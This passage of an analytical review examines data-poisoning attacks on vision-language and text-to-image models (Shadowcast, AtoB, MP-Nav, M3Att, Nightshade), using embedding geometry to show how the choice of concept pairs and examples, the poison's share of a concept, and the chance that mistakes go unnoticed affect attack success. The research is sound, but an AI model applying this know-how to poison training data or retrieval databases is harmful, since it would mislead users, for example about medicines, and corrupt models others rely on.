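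Jian and Yang's results suggest that dissimilarity between concepts does not fully explain why the attack fails. Red and green traffic lights are very similar, and the photos of Trump and Biden came from Xu and colleagues' own collection, yet the attack rarely worked. However, Jian and Yang used a different form of training, direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers to the same question. They suggest that matching embeddings is too crude for this kind of training, because the differences in meaning between answers are finer than those between class labels. But Shadowcast changed free-form answers in LLaVA-1.5, so fine differences in wording can't be an obstacle in every setting. The altered photos may also have stayed too far from their targets in Qwen3-VL's embedding space.

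Jian and Yang's own method did work on Qwen3-VL under the same limit on pixel changes, succeeding in 79.8% of tests for Trump and Biden, 66.5% for the cars and 98.0% for the traffic lights. It alters each photo to make training push the model towards the wrong answer, rather than to match embeddings. *CBV* (2026) presents a clean-label attack that uses a trigger and tests it on four models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The attack was about as effective as earlier ones with visibly wrong text.

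No one appears to have published a case of Shadowcast succeeding on a newer model through ordinary instruction tuning, the setting Xu and colleagues designed it for. The existing failures don't rule it out, because one benchmark used a very dissimilar pair of concepts and kept correct examples of the source, and the other study used a different kind of training.

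## How a concept centre is computed from images and captions

A concept such as "boat" covers thousands of photos and captions, each with its own embedding. A concept centre averages these embeddings into a single vector, so two concepts can be compared with one cosine similarity. *MP-Nav* needs such a measure to find similar pairs. Without one, it is also hard to test the claim that cars and bananas have too little in common for Shadowcast to work. The formulas below give the general construction, but individual attacks can normalise or weight the embeddings differently.

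### Image, text and shared centres

Let $F$ be the image encoder and $G$ the text encoder, and let concept A have $n$ images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $k$ captions $c_1,\dots,c_k$. The image centre, text centre and shared centre are

$$i_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{F(x_j)}{\lVert F(x_j)\rVert},\qquad t_A=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{G(c_j)}{\lVert G(c_j)\rVert},\qquad m_A=\frac{i_A+t_A}{2}$$

Dividing each embedding by its length gives it a length of 1, so an image with an unusually long embedding doesn't count for more than the others.

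The centres are usually shorter than 1, because embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel. The squared length of $i_A$ is the average cosine over all pairs of A's images, including each image paired with itself. If 25 boat photos have an average cosine of 0.6 with one another, their centre has a length of about 0.78. Content that the images share adds up in the average, and unrelated content tends to cancel. Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025), in *Concept Retrieval*, use the centre's length to score how consistently a set of images shows one concept.

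The lengths of $i_A$ and $t_A$ also affect the shared centre $m_A$. If A's captions resemble one another more than its photos do, $t_A$ is longer than $i_A$ and has more influence on the direction of $m_A$. Scaling both to length 1 before averaging gives them equal influence.

### Four similarities in one score

Multiplying out the dot product of two shared centres gives

$$m_A\cdot m_B=\tfrac14\left(i_A\cdot i_B+t_A\cdot t_B+i_A\cdot t_B+t_A\cdot i_B\right)$$

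To get the cosine, divide by the lengths of the two centres:

$$\cos(m_A,m_B)=\frac{i_A\cdot i_B+t_A\cdot t_B+i_A\cdot t_B+t_A\cdot i_B}{4\,\lVert m_A\rVert\,\lVert m_B\rVert}$$

Each term in the numerator is an average cosine between individual examples:

| Term | Examples compared | Connection to the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| $i_A\cdot i_B$ | Photos of A and photos of B | Shadowcast has to move a photo of B to the embedding of a photo of A |
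| $t_A\cdot t_B$ | Captions of A and captions of B | Shows how close the two concepts are in text |
| $i_A\cdot t_B$ | Photos of A and captions of B | Shows how well B's captions already fit A's photos |
| $t_A\cdot i_B$ | Captions of A and photos of B | Equals the average starting similarity of AtoB's poison pairs, if the attacker draws both parts at random |

A two-dimensional example shows what the combined score can hide. Suppose A, B and C are three medicines, that all photos of one medicine have the same embedding, and that all its captions do too. An angle is then enough to describe each vector:

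| Medicine | Photos | Captions | Shared centre | Length of centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0° | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | 0° | 60° | (0.75, 0.433) | 0.866 |
| C | 30° | 30° | (0.866, 0.5) | 1 |

B's packet looks just like A's, but its captions describe a different drug. C differs moderately from A in both packet and captions.

For A and B, the four terms are 1 for the photos, 0.5 for the captions, 0.5 for A's photos with B's captions, and 1 for A's captions with B's photos. Their average is 0.75, and dividing by the product of the two centres' lengths gives a cosine of 0.866. For A and C, all four terms are 0.866 and both centres have length 1, so the cosine is also 0.866.

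By this score, B and C are equally similar to A. But a photo of B has the same embedding as a photo of A, while a photo of C would have to move by 30 degrees to match it, which matters a great deal in Shadowcast. The score also doesn't show that A and B have very different captions. B's centre is shorter because its photo and caption embeddings point in different directions, but the cosine divides by length and so removes this information. It is therefore useful to compare the four terms and the lengths as well as the final score.

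Averaging can hide a similar conflict within a single training pair, when the image lies among photos of one concept and the caption lies among texts about another. Li and colleagues measure this conflict by finding the pair's nearest neighbours by image, then those examples' nearest neighbours by text. They repeat the two steps in the opposite order and compare the results. This measure alone caught 75% of *MP-Nav*'s poison pairs at a threshold that also flagged 5% of clean pairs.

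### The modality gap

Medicine A's photos and captions point in the same direction, which is unrealistic. In CLIP, image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the joint space, even when a photo and its caption match. Researchers call this the modality gap. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses the common measure, the distance between the mean image embedding $\mu_I$ and the mean text embedding $\mu_T$:

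$$\Delta=\mu_I-\mu_T,\qquad \text{gap}=\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The gap affects the four terms of the concept score differently. Averaged over all combinations of concepts with equal weight, $i_A\cdot i_B$ equals $\lVert\mu_I\rVert^2$, $t_A\cdot t_B$ equals $\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2$, and the two mixed terms equal $\mu_I\cdot\mu_T$. The image-to-image and caption-to-caption terms therefore exceed the mixed terms by an average of $\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, which is 0.32 for a gap of 0.8. If two concepts have an image-to-image similarity of 0.60 and an image-to-caption similarity of 0.28, a gap of that size could by itself explain the difference.

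The shared centre also lies between the image region and the text region, where there may be no real images or captions. A photo's distance from $m_A$ then depends partly on how close the photo is to the text region, which matters when selecting poison examples by distance.

CLIP can reach a low loss without closing the gap between image and caption embeddings. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the probabilities unchanged, so similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 give the same loss as 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Small differences in similarity are enough for a low loss because CLIP's temperature falls to about 0.01 during training. At that temperature, if the right caption's similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than a wrong caption's, the right caption is about 22,000 times as probable.

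An early explanation for the gap was that encoders with different random starting weights place their embeddings in different narrow cones, and training fails to bring the cones together. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested whether a gap would appear without this initial separation. They gave two small image encoders identical starting weights and trained them on differently altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The embeddings overlapped at first, but at a temperature of 0.01 they separated almost immediately. Different starting weights can't explain this result, and neither can differences between pictures and language, because both encoders processed pictures.

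Mager and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to the wrong pairs in the loss. Each wrong pair contains one image and one text, so training can make the pairs less similar by moving the two encoders' outputs to different regions. They added wrong pairs from within one modality, such as two images, so that separating the encoders' outputs helps less. When they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with the new loss, the gap shrank, retrieval remained as good as with the original loss, and zero-shot classification improved on all four benchmarks.

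The digit experiment is good evidence that the loss can create a gap by itself, but it doesn't rule out other causes in CLIP. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) lists several that researchers have proposed, including the starting weights and the different amounts of information in images and text. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) gives another account, that training gets stuck in solutions where the model matches images and captions fairly well but leaves them far apart. This is compatible with Mager and colleagues' explanation.

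### Why raw cosines look high

All concept centres contain some of the same material. Web photos have visual features in common, for instance, and captions often have similar sentence patterns. Write each shared centre as $m_A=\mu+a$, where $\mu$ is the mean of all the concepts' centres and $a$ is the part specific to A. Suppose $\mu$ has length 0.6, the specific parts $a$ and $b$ of two concepts have length 0.3, and both are at right angles to $\mu$. Then

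$$\cos(m_A,m_B)=\frac{0.36+0.09\cos(a,b)}{0.45}$$

| Cosine of the specific parts | Cosine of the full centres |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Two concepts with nothing specific in common still score 0.80, which could easily be mistaken for strong similarity. In this example, the ranking is more reliable than the raw score because the full cosine rises whenever the specific cosine does.

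Rankings can also go wrong when the specific parts differ in length. A broad concept whose specific part is only 0.1 long scores 0.88 against an unrelated concept from the example, the same as two of the narrower concepts whose specific parts have a cosine of 0.4. Broad concepts can therefore appear similar to almost every other concept.

Subtracting the mean addresses both problems, because it removes the average gap and the component common to all concepts. One subtracts $\mu_I$ from each image centre and $\mu_T$ from each text centre, then recalculates the four terms and the cosine. The means should include many concepts and weight them equally, so that the most photographed concepts do not dominate. With only two concepts, subtraction always leaves vectors pointing in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1 however similar the concepts are. With 20 unrelated concepts, the average cosine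 after subtraction would be only about −0.05.

Mean subtraction would remove the whole gap between image and text embeddings if that gap were a constant offset. *COMET* (2026), a study of audio and text, describes a model in which matching embeddings differ by a constant offset plus random noise. However, *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that the difference in means explains most of the gap but not the full mismatch between images and text. The two sets of embeddings can also differ in shape and spread, which the distance between their means does not measure.

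The same paper reports that most earlier attempts to remove the gap, by shifting the means or discarding certain directions, made the embeddings worse at matching images with text. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) also notes that a smaller gap does not always improve performance. These results concern embeddings that a model then uses for search or classification, so they are weaker evidence against subtracting the mean only to compare concepts. That comparison still needs to be checked against attack results.

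Another option is to keep the raw cosine and measure how unusual it is. Nizan and colleagues do this to score how relevant a concept is to an image, because they found raw similarity too general. They subtract the average similarity across the dataset, divide by the standard deviation and convert the result to a percentile. The same method would work for pairs of concepts. If cosines across all pairs averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04, a cosine of 0.88 would be two standard deviations above average, at about the 98th percentile of a normal distribution.

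### Sources of error

If all the embeddings go into one average, the centre depends on the ratio of captions to images. A pooled centre would be five-sixths text with COCO's five captions per image but half text in a dataset with one caption per image, so the two centres would differ by a third of the modality gap even if they represented the same concept. Averaging each modality separately, as in the formula for $m_A$, avoids this. It doesn't make the image and text averages equally accurate, though, and five captions of the same photo provide less information than captions of five different photos.

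Few examples make a centre inaccurate. If a concept's true image centre is $c$ and the attacker averages $n$ independently drawn images, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert i_A-c\rVert^2=\frac{1-\lVert c\rVert^2}{n}$$

When $c$ has length 0.8, the typical error is 0.30 with four images, 0.12 with 25 and 0.06 with 100. An error of 0.30 is as large as the concept-specific part in the earlier example. Random errors also tend to make a centre too long, which lowers its cosine with other centres. With four images, the cosine would fall by about 6%, so a rare concept can look more distinctive than it is.

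Most photos contain more than one concept. People, buildings and dogs may appear in some boat photos, and their effects will partly cancel in the concept centre if they vary enough. Water appears in nearly all boat photos, so its effect remains, and boats could score as similar to surfboards because of the water around both. Subtracting the mean of all concepts removes little of this effect, since most concepts have no connection with water. To remove a concept they have already identified, Nizan and colleagues subtract the part of an embedding that lies along that concept's main directions. This could remove water from the embeddings of boat photos, but it might also remove features that help the encoder distinguish boats from other objects.

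Broad concepts can form several clusters. Photos labelled "medicine" might show packets, bottles or loose tablets. If half the embeddings point one way and half point at right angles to that, the centre lies 45 degrees from both groups and represents neither. Its length of 0.71 indicates a wide spread, but a single loose cluster could have a centre of the same length. The distribution of pairwise cosines distinguishes these cases better, because two tight clusters produce one peak for pairs within a cluster and another for pairs across clusters. If both peaks appear, separate centres for packets and tablets would be more useful than one for medicine.

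A centre also depends on the encoder that produced it. Two encoders can give embeddings with the same number of dimensions but unrelated axes, so their coordinates can't be compared directly. An attacker without access to the victim's encoder can only hope that another encoder ranks the concepts similarly. The size of the modality gap also varies between models. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that, in CLIP models trained on the CC12M dataset, the gap on COCO generally shrank as either encoder grew, but rose slightly when the largest text encoders were combined with the two largest image encoders. The same raw cosine may therefore mean something different in a small open model than in a larger one.

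Defenders who use fixed encoders have the same problem, and Li and colleagues report that their filter is sensitive to the choice of encoder. Repeating the concept ranking with several encoders would show which pairs of concepts are similar in only one encoder's embedding space.

### Prompts, descriptions and unlabelled clusters

The simplest substitute for a centre is the embedding of a single prompt, such as "A photo of a {class}", which Mager and colleagues use in their zero-shot tests. A prompt needs no example images or captions, but its embedding depends on how the text encoder handles the concept's name. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and an encoder may represent the brand name of a rare medicine poorly. A single prompt also gives no information about how photos of the concept vary.

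Averaging several descriptions reduces the effect of any one wording. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, a backdoor attack on CLIP and similar models, use the pretrained text encoder to calculate

$$\bar t^*=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}G_0(c)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of descriptions of the target class and $G_0$ is the encoder before poisoning. They use this centre to choose captions for the poison. For images, they calculate a separate mean from photos of the target, such as bananas. Keeping the two means apart suits an attack that treats images and text differently, and it avoids placing a centre in the gap between them.

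Attackers can also find centres without knowing which concepts the data contain. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this in an attack called M3Att. They use K-means, an algorithm that divides embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, to sort medical images into 40 groups. They then take the 50 images nearest the middle of each group and average their embeddings:

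$$\mu_r=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{N}_r}F(x)$$

Here, $\mathcal{N}_r$ contains the 50 central images of cluster $r$. Leaving out the rest reduces the influence of unusual images near the cluster's edge. This average doesn't use captions, so it corresponds to $i_A$, not the shared centre $m_A$.

A cluster might contain X-rays of one disease, or X-rays with the same orientation and brightness, so it need not match a category that a doctor would name. This matters less for M3Att than for an attack that swaps two named medicines, because M3Att aims to have false entries retrieved for many different queries. The attack alters one image per cluster to bring its embedding close to $\mu_r$, then pairs the image with a misleading medical text. Yang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the approach should transfer between encoders because the clusters reflect the medical data more than any particular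 model. Their experiments use three different retrieval models, CLIP, BGE-VL and SigLIP.

M3Att poisons a database that the system searches when someone asks a question, and the language model receives the retrieved entries along with the question. The model's weights never change, so deleting the false entries ends the attack. Deleting AtoB's or Shadowcast's poison pairs from the dataset would not repair a model already trained on them.

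## Why the choice of concept pair changes attack success

An attacker using AtoB or Shadowcast must first choose two concepts, one of which the model should mistake for the other. *MP-Nav* (Multimodal Poison Navigator) chooses them by searching for pairs with similar meanings, then selects examples of each concept in a separate step. The original attack turns those examples into poison pairs in its usual way, so *MP-Nav* is an add-on to existing attacks.

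Zhang and colleagues say that random choices weakened earlier attacks and sometimes made them fail. They report that *MP-Nav* significantly improved both the attack on image search and the attack on questions about images, while preserving the models' utility across several datasets. They report this result for the whole tool, which also selects examples, so it doesn't show how much choosing similar concepts contributes on its own.

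The word "random" also describes AtoB's concept pairs better than Shadowcast's. AtoB pairs sheep with aeroplanes, which have little in common, but for Shadowcast's label attacks Xu and colleagues paired one American president with another and one dashboard warning light with another. Selecting for similarity adds less when the pairs are already this close.

Li and colleagues independently tested *MP-Nav* in the fine-tuning of a generative model, as one of 19 attack configurations used to evaluate a defence. With no defence, it succeeded 94.33% of the time. There was no matching run on random pairs, so the result confirms that the attack can work but not that similar concepts are the reason.

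### The gap that the poison has to close

Similar concepts should be easier to attack because they are close together in embedding space. A search for concept A goes wrong when a photo of concept B scores higher than the photos of A. If the concepts are similar, B's photos already score almost as high, so the poison doesn't have to change the scores as much.

The table compares an illustrative caption about A with three photos. The last column gives each photo's weight in CLIP's loss relative to the correct photo. It assumes a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01, so the loss multiplies similarities by 100 (the logit scale) before comparing them.

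| Photo | Similarity to the caption | Gap to the right photo | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caption's own photo of A | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| A similar concept | 0.27 | 0.03 | $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ |
| A distant concept | 0.15 | 0.15 | $e^{-15} \approx 3\times10^{-7}$ |

The poison has to close a gap of 0.03 for the similar concept and 0.15 for the distant one, five times as much. These values are realistic for CLIP. Yang and colleagues measured their training data with a pretrained CLIP model and found similarities of around 0.25 for clean pairs and around 0.15 for poison pairs of sheep captions and aeroplane photos, so the typical gap for these distant concepts was about 0.10.

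### Why clean training favours distant pairs

The weights in the table also show a disadvantage of attacking similar concepts. In clean training, the loss pushes B's photo away from A's caption with a strength of $p/\tau$, where $p$ is the photo's probability. If the batch contains only the right photo and one wrong one, this push is 4.7 for the similar concept and 0.00003 for the distant one, so clean training pushes the similar pair apart about 150,000 times more strongly.

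It hardly resists the poison at all while the gap is wide:

| Remaining gap | Push from a clean pair that separates the concepts |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.00003 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 |
| 0.03 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 50 |

A poison pair pushes in the other direction with a strength of nearly 100 when the model assigns its photo a very low probability. The distant concept has further to move, but it meets almost no resistance for most of the way. Resistance reaches the level that the similar concept met from the start only when the gap has narrowed to 0.03, so a gap five times as wide is less than five times as hard to close.

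The push from the poison pair depends on what else is in the batch. If the only other photo is the correct photo of A, the poison pair starts with a push of 95 for the similar concept and 100 for the distant one, so the distant concept has only a slight advantage.

But many batches contain no photo of A. Suppose a batch has 128 pairs, and the other 127 photos all have a similarity of 0.15 to the poisoned caption. The similar concept's photo has a similarity of 0.27, so the model already gives it a probability of 99.9%, and the push falls to 0.08. The distant concept's photo is no more similar to the caption than the other 127 are, so its push is 99, more than 1,000 times as strong. In such a batch, the poison pair of similar concepts barely changes the model, because the model already matches the photo to the false caption.

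These batches may be common when the source concept is rare. Flickr-PASCAL has 125 labelled clean sheep pairs among roughly 160,000, so only about one batch in ten would contain one. Unlabelled sheep photos in Flickr would raise that share, and real batches also contain photos that match the caption better than 0.15, so the contrast would be less extreme. Even so, an attacker who picks a similar concept relies more on the batch containing photos of A for comparison.

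### Where training would settle

The starting gap might not matter at all if training continued for long enough. Suppose a share $f$ of A's captions come with a photo of B and the rest come with a photo of A. Suppose also that the loss always compares one photo of each. The loss is lowest when the model gives B's photo a probability of exactly $f$, which happens when

$$s_A-s_B=\tau\ln\frac{1-f}{f}$$

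Here, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the caption's similarities to the two photos. The starting similarities do not appear in the formula. At $\tau = 0.01$, it gives these final gaps:

| Share of A's captions that are poisoned | Final gap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.046 |
| 5% | 0.029 |
| 10% | 0.022 |
| 50% | 0 |

With 1% poison, the distant concept's gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.046, while the similar concept's gap grows from 0.03 to 0.046. The poison still affects the similar pair, since clean training alone would push the two concepts further apart. But the poison can't bring them closer than they started unless it makes up nearly 5% of A's captions.

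Real training differs from this calculation in ways that could restore the advantage of similar concepts. Fine-tuning is short, so a distant pair may not reach its final gap. Adjusting one similarity also affects others, because every caption passes through the same text encoder. Pulling sheep captions towards aeroplanes may require changes that training on clean captions about farms and animals then reverses. Two kinds of boat both appear with water, harbours and sails, so a false link between them conflicts with much less of the clean data.

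AtoB already worked well after one or two passes through the data, which suggests that the embedding distance between sheep and aeroplanes was not a great obstacle. But this was only one concept pair, with as many poison pairs as labelled clean ones. The initial distance could matter more with a lower share of poison or fewer training steps.

The argument is different for Shadowcast because a generative model learns to give the training text a high probability when it receives the image, rather than to push wrong pairs apart. If photos of A and B have similar embeddings, clean examples of B can help the attack, because the model may also apply text it learns for B's photos to A's. Clean examples of A hinder the attack and can also protect nearby photos of B. A rare source concept would therefore be especially easy to poison if the destination concept is similar and common. If the concepts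 are distant, clean examples of B help little, and the poison has to create the link alone.

These effects oppose each other, so geometry alone can't predict whether similar pairs are easier to attack. The net effect also depends on the training objective, the length of training and the number of clean examples, and only experiments can determine it.

### Results for every pair of 20 classes

Yang and colleagues came close to such an experiment when they ran AtoB on all combinations of PASCAL's 20 classes. Because direction matters, the 20 classes give 380 attacks, one from each class to every other. The classes include similar pairs, such as sheep and cows or chairs and sofas, as well as many distant ones.

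In most cases, the average MinRank was around 10. Most of the 380 pairs are not especially similar, so a randomly chosen pair evidently produces a working attack fairly often. Sheep-to-aeroplane, the distant pair that Yang and colleagues used by default, reached a MinRank of 2.2, which is much better than typical. If similarity were the main influence on success, this pair should have done worse than most.

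However, a MinRank of 10 may reflect only a small change in the model. The test set has 500 photos, 25 from each class, so in a random ordering the first photo from the wanted class would come at about rank 19 on average. A model's ranking isn't random, and in one test the pretrained model placed the first aeroplane at rank 48 in a search for sheep. Rank 10 would be a large change for that pair, but it might be a small one for sheep and cows, because an unpoisoned model could well place a cow that high.

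Attacks were noticeably harder when the destination concept was people. Yang and colleagues looked through the training photos and found people in many that had other labels, including a group sitting on chairs and a man with a laptop in a photo labelled as a monitor. The data therefore contained many more clean examples of people than were labelled as such, and Yang and colleagues argue that these made the poison less effective.

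The scoring could also explain part of this result, because only photos labelled "person" counted as hits. If the poison taught the model to return people in a search for sheep, it might return the photo of the group on chairs, and the test would count that as a miss. Relabelling every test photo that contains a person would show how much of the difficulty comes from the scoring.

Either explanation is a problem for selecting pairs by similarity alone. The cosine between two concept centres is the same in both directions, so sheep-to-person and person-to-sheep get the same score. Yang and colleagues found that attacks were unusually difficult when people were the destination, but did not report this when people were the source. A selection method would also need to consider how common each concept is and how often it appears in photos of other things.

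Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether the attack worked beyond their default pair. Their sweep was enough for that, but they did not relate the results to the similarity of the classes. The same 380 attacks could test the claim behind *MP-Nav* if someone compared each pair's similarity with the change the poison caused. It would be best to also test the four similarities behind the concept score separately.

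### Comparing the poisoned model with a clean one

The change in score after poisoning matters more than the final score because a clean model already confuses similar concepts. A search for sheep may return a cow even if nobody has touched the training data. Counting that cow as a successful attack would make similar pairs look easier to poison than they are.

Consider two attacks with made-up results:

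| | Similar pair | Distant pair |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@10, clean model | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Hit@10, poisoned model | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gain | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Share of the possible gain | 83% | 90% |

The similar pair has the higher final score, but the poison changed far more searches for the distant pair. Comparing the gains alone is not quite fair either, since the similar pair could have gained at most 0.30. The last row therefore divides each gain by the largest gain possible for that pair. By that measure the attacks are fairly close, though the distant pair is still ahead.

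The final score measures the user's risk, because a person who searches for medicine A and finds medicine B is just as badly off even if the clean model would have made the same mistake. The gain over the clean model measures what the attacker achieved, so it is the number needed to support a claim that similar concepts make poisoning more effective.

The baseline must also use the right searches. Yang and colleagues' tests of the pretrained model with the source concept's own captions give a better idea of existing confusion than their baseline of random captions:

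| Hit@10 | Random captions | Source captions, pretrained model | Source captions, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep to aeroplane | 0.200 | 0.032 | 0.936 |
| Boat to dog | 0.116 | 0.140 | 0.516 |

Sheep captions returned aeroplanes much less often than random captions did, so the random baseline understates the attack's gain as 0.74 instead of 0.90. For boats and dogs, it slightly overstates the gain. The overstatement would probably be much larger for sheep and cows, because few random captions describe cows, but many sheep captions describe fields and grass, which could also match images of cows.

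Hit@K is a poor measure for very similar concepts. A clean model that made no mistakes on PASCAL would return all 25 sheep first, and the next photo might be a cow, so Hit@30 could be close to 1 without any poison. Researchers could instead count how often a photo of B scores higher than the caption's own photo of A. This number should be low for a clean model even when the concepts are similar, and it doesn't depend on how many photos of each concept the collection contains.

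For generative models, the equivalent is the rate at which a clean model gives the attacker's answer. In Xu and colleagues' task about video games, the clean model already gave that answer for about half of the images. Li and colleagues' run of *MP-Nav* doesn't seem to have this problem. When their filter removed all the poison pairs, along with 4.45% of the clean data, the success rate fell from 94.33% to 0.67%. The filtered model is not a perfect substitute for a clean one, because its clean accuracy also fell from 88.33% to 74.17%, but such a low success rate suggests that nearly all of the confusion came from the poison.

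An experiment could isolate the effect of similarity by comparing similar and random concept pairs, with the same number of poison pairs and clean source examples for each and with poison examples selected at random. For every concept pair, a clean model would also be trained and tested on the same questions as the poisoned model. If poisoning still increased attack success more for similar concepts, neither confusion already present in the clean model nor better poison examples could explain the difference.

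### How poison for one concept affects its neighbours

Research on text-to-image models had already shown that poisoning one concept also affects others. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tried to make image generators produce the wrong thing for ordinary words, such as a cat when asked for a dog. Artists could use the method to discourage companies from training on their work without permission.

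The simple version of their attack resembles AtoB. It pairs texts that contain the source word with images of the destination concept, and it took 500 to 1,000 pairs to corrupt a concept. Their optimised version, much like Shadowcast, alters the images in ways that people can't easily see, and it needed far fewer pairs. With 50 samples, it had a high probability of making Stable Diffusion SDXL, then a new model, draw cows when someone asked for cars.

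Shan and colleagues chose concepts in the opposite way to *MP-Nav*. Their simple attack calls for a destination "unrelated" to the source, although one of their pairs, dogs and cats, is related. Their success with cars and cows is further evidence that an attack can work on distant concepts, at least in an image generator.

They say the attack needs few samples because training data about any one concept is scarce. The LAION-Aesthetic dataset they examined has 600 million image-text pairs, but the word "dog" appears in only about 0.1% of them, and more than 92% of the concepts each appear in less than 0.04%. The attacker only has to outweigh the clean data about one concept and closely related concepts.

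To count those relatives, Shan and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder and treated two words as related if the distance between their embeddings was below a threshold based on synonyms. The amount of related data varied enormously:

| Concept | Pairs that contain the word | Pairs that contain the word or a related one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% | 31 |
| Portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19 |
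| Dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 2.1 |
| Anime | 0.027% | 0.036% | 1.3 |

"Sculpture" and "anime" are about equally common as words, but "sculpture" has 27 times as much clean data when related words are included. Clean data should therefore dilute the poison much more for "sculpture". An attacker who considers only how similar the destination is could choose a source concept with many neighbours in embedding space that reinforce its correct meaning. The number of neighbours around the source concept may matter as much as its distance from the destination.

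Poisoning a concept also affects nearby concepts. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the damage extended to "dragon" and to the name of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, so replacing the poisoned word with a related one didn't avoid the problem. When they poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL, the model could no longer generate meaningful images for any prompt.

The same thing could happen in a vision-language model. If it learns to treat sheep as aeroplanes, it may also return aeroplanes for lambs and goats, and these errors would be easy to notice. If it learns to mistake one medicine for a similar one, the two probably share neighbours, so the spread would add more confusion among medicines the model already struggles to tell apart. This could make poison between similar concepts harder to discover, even if it affects just as many concepts.

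*Nightshade* can't confirm this, because it tests image generators, which have a different training objective and produce images instead of ranking or describing them. AtoB's utility scores can't confirm it either, because they are averages over many classes. Measuring the spread requires testing neighbouring concepts at different distances from the source and subtracting the clean model's errors on each one.

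### When a similar mistake is more harmful

A model's mistake is more likely to go unnoticed when it confuses similar concepts. A user will ignore a model that identifies a packet of tablets as an aeroplane, but the name of another medicine in a similar packet sounds reasonable. Zhang and colleagues mention healthcare and autonomous vehicles as areas where poisoning could be dangerous.

Similarity in embedding space is a poor guide to how harmful it would be to confuse two concepts, because embeddings reflect how people photograph and describe things. Two brands of the same painkiller may have very similar photos and captions, but confusing them could be harmless if the dose is the same. Red and green traffic lights are also similar, and confusing them could be fatal.

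The harm also depends on whether a person checks the answer. The numbers below are again made up, and the distant mistake is the more costly one:

| | Similar pair | Distant pair |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned model makes the mistake | 80% | 90% |
| A person who sees the answer fails to notice | 50% | 2% |
| Cost of an uncorrected mistake | 10 | 50 |
| Expected cost with a person checking | 4 | 0.9 |
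| Expected cost with nobody checking | 8 | 45 |

The similar pair does over four times as much harm as the distant pair when a person checks the model's answers. If nobody checks them, the distant pair does over five times as much harm as the similar one, because nobody filters out its absurd answers. This would be the case for a vehicle that acts directly on the model's output, or for software that sorts thousands of images without review.

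Many attackers can't choose the easiest pair because their goal determines both concepts. For example, a company might want to divert searches from a competitor's product to its own, or someone might want a model to misidentify a particular politician. *MP-Nav* is more useful to an attacker who would accept any harmful confusion, or to a developer who wants to find a model's weakest pairs before an attacker does. The success rate on pairs selected for their weakness would overstate the risk to a typical pair, so a developer who is worried about two particular medicines should test those two directly.

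## How the choice of poisoned examples changes attack success

An attacker who has chosen two concepts can build the poison pairs from many photos and captions of each. AtoB and Shadowcast choose among them at random. A better selection could make the same number of poison pairs more effective, which matters most when the source concept has a lot of clean data.

### Dilution within one concept

Suppose a dataset of a million pairs contains 100 poison pairs, a poison rate of 0.01%. If the source concept has 900 clean pairs, the poison makes up 10% of the pairs about that concept. Most of the other 999,000 pairs have nothing to do with the false link and do little to correct it, so the 10% describes the attacker's position better than the 0.01%. With the number of poison pairs fixed at 100, the two figures can change independently:

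| Total pairs | Clean pairs about the source concept | Poison rate | Poison's share of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 900 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 2 million | 900 | 0.005% | 10% |
| 2 million | 1,800 | 0.005% | 5.3% |
| 1 million | 9,900 | 0.01% | 1% |

Adding a million unrelated pairs halves the poison rate but doesn't change the poison's share of the pairs about the targeted concept. Adding 9,000 clean pairs about that concept cuts this share to a tenth, even if the poison rate stays the same.

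*Nightshade* (Shan et al.) relies on the fact that most concepts make up only a small share of the training data. But a concept that appears in 0.04% of LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million pairs still has 240,000 pairs. An attacker would need about 27,000 poison pairs to make up 10% of that concept's data. That is far fewer than the 67 million needed for 10% of the whole dataset, but it is still a lot to place on the web. Not every attack needs a 10% share. Sparsity helps an attacker most with very rare concepts and small fine-tuning datasets.

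Smaller datasets have many concepts with few clean examples. *ToxicTextCLIP* found fewer than 30 relevant captions for more than half of ImageNet's classes in a collection of a million image-text pairs. If one of these classes were the source concept, 30 poison pairs could outnumber the clean ones.

Rare concepts can also hinder an attack, because the attacker needs captions to make the poison. AtoB copies captions of the source concept, so a rare source is easy to poison but provides few captions to copy. *ToxicTextCLIP* pairs captions about the destination class with a photo of something else, so when the destination is rare and has few captions, it generates more.

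### Why similar examples reinforce one another

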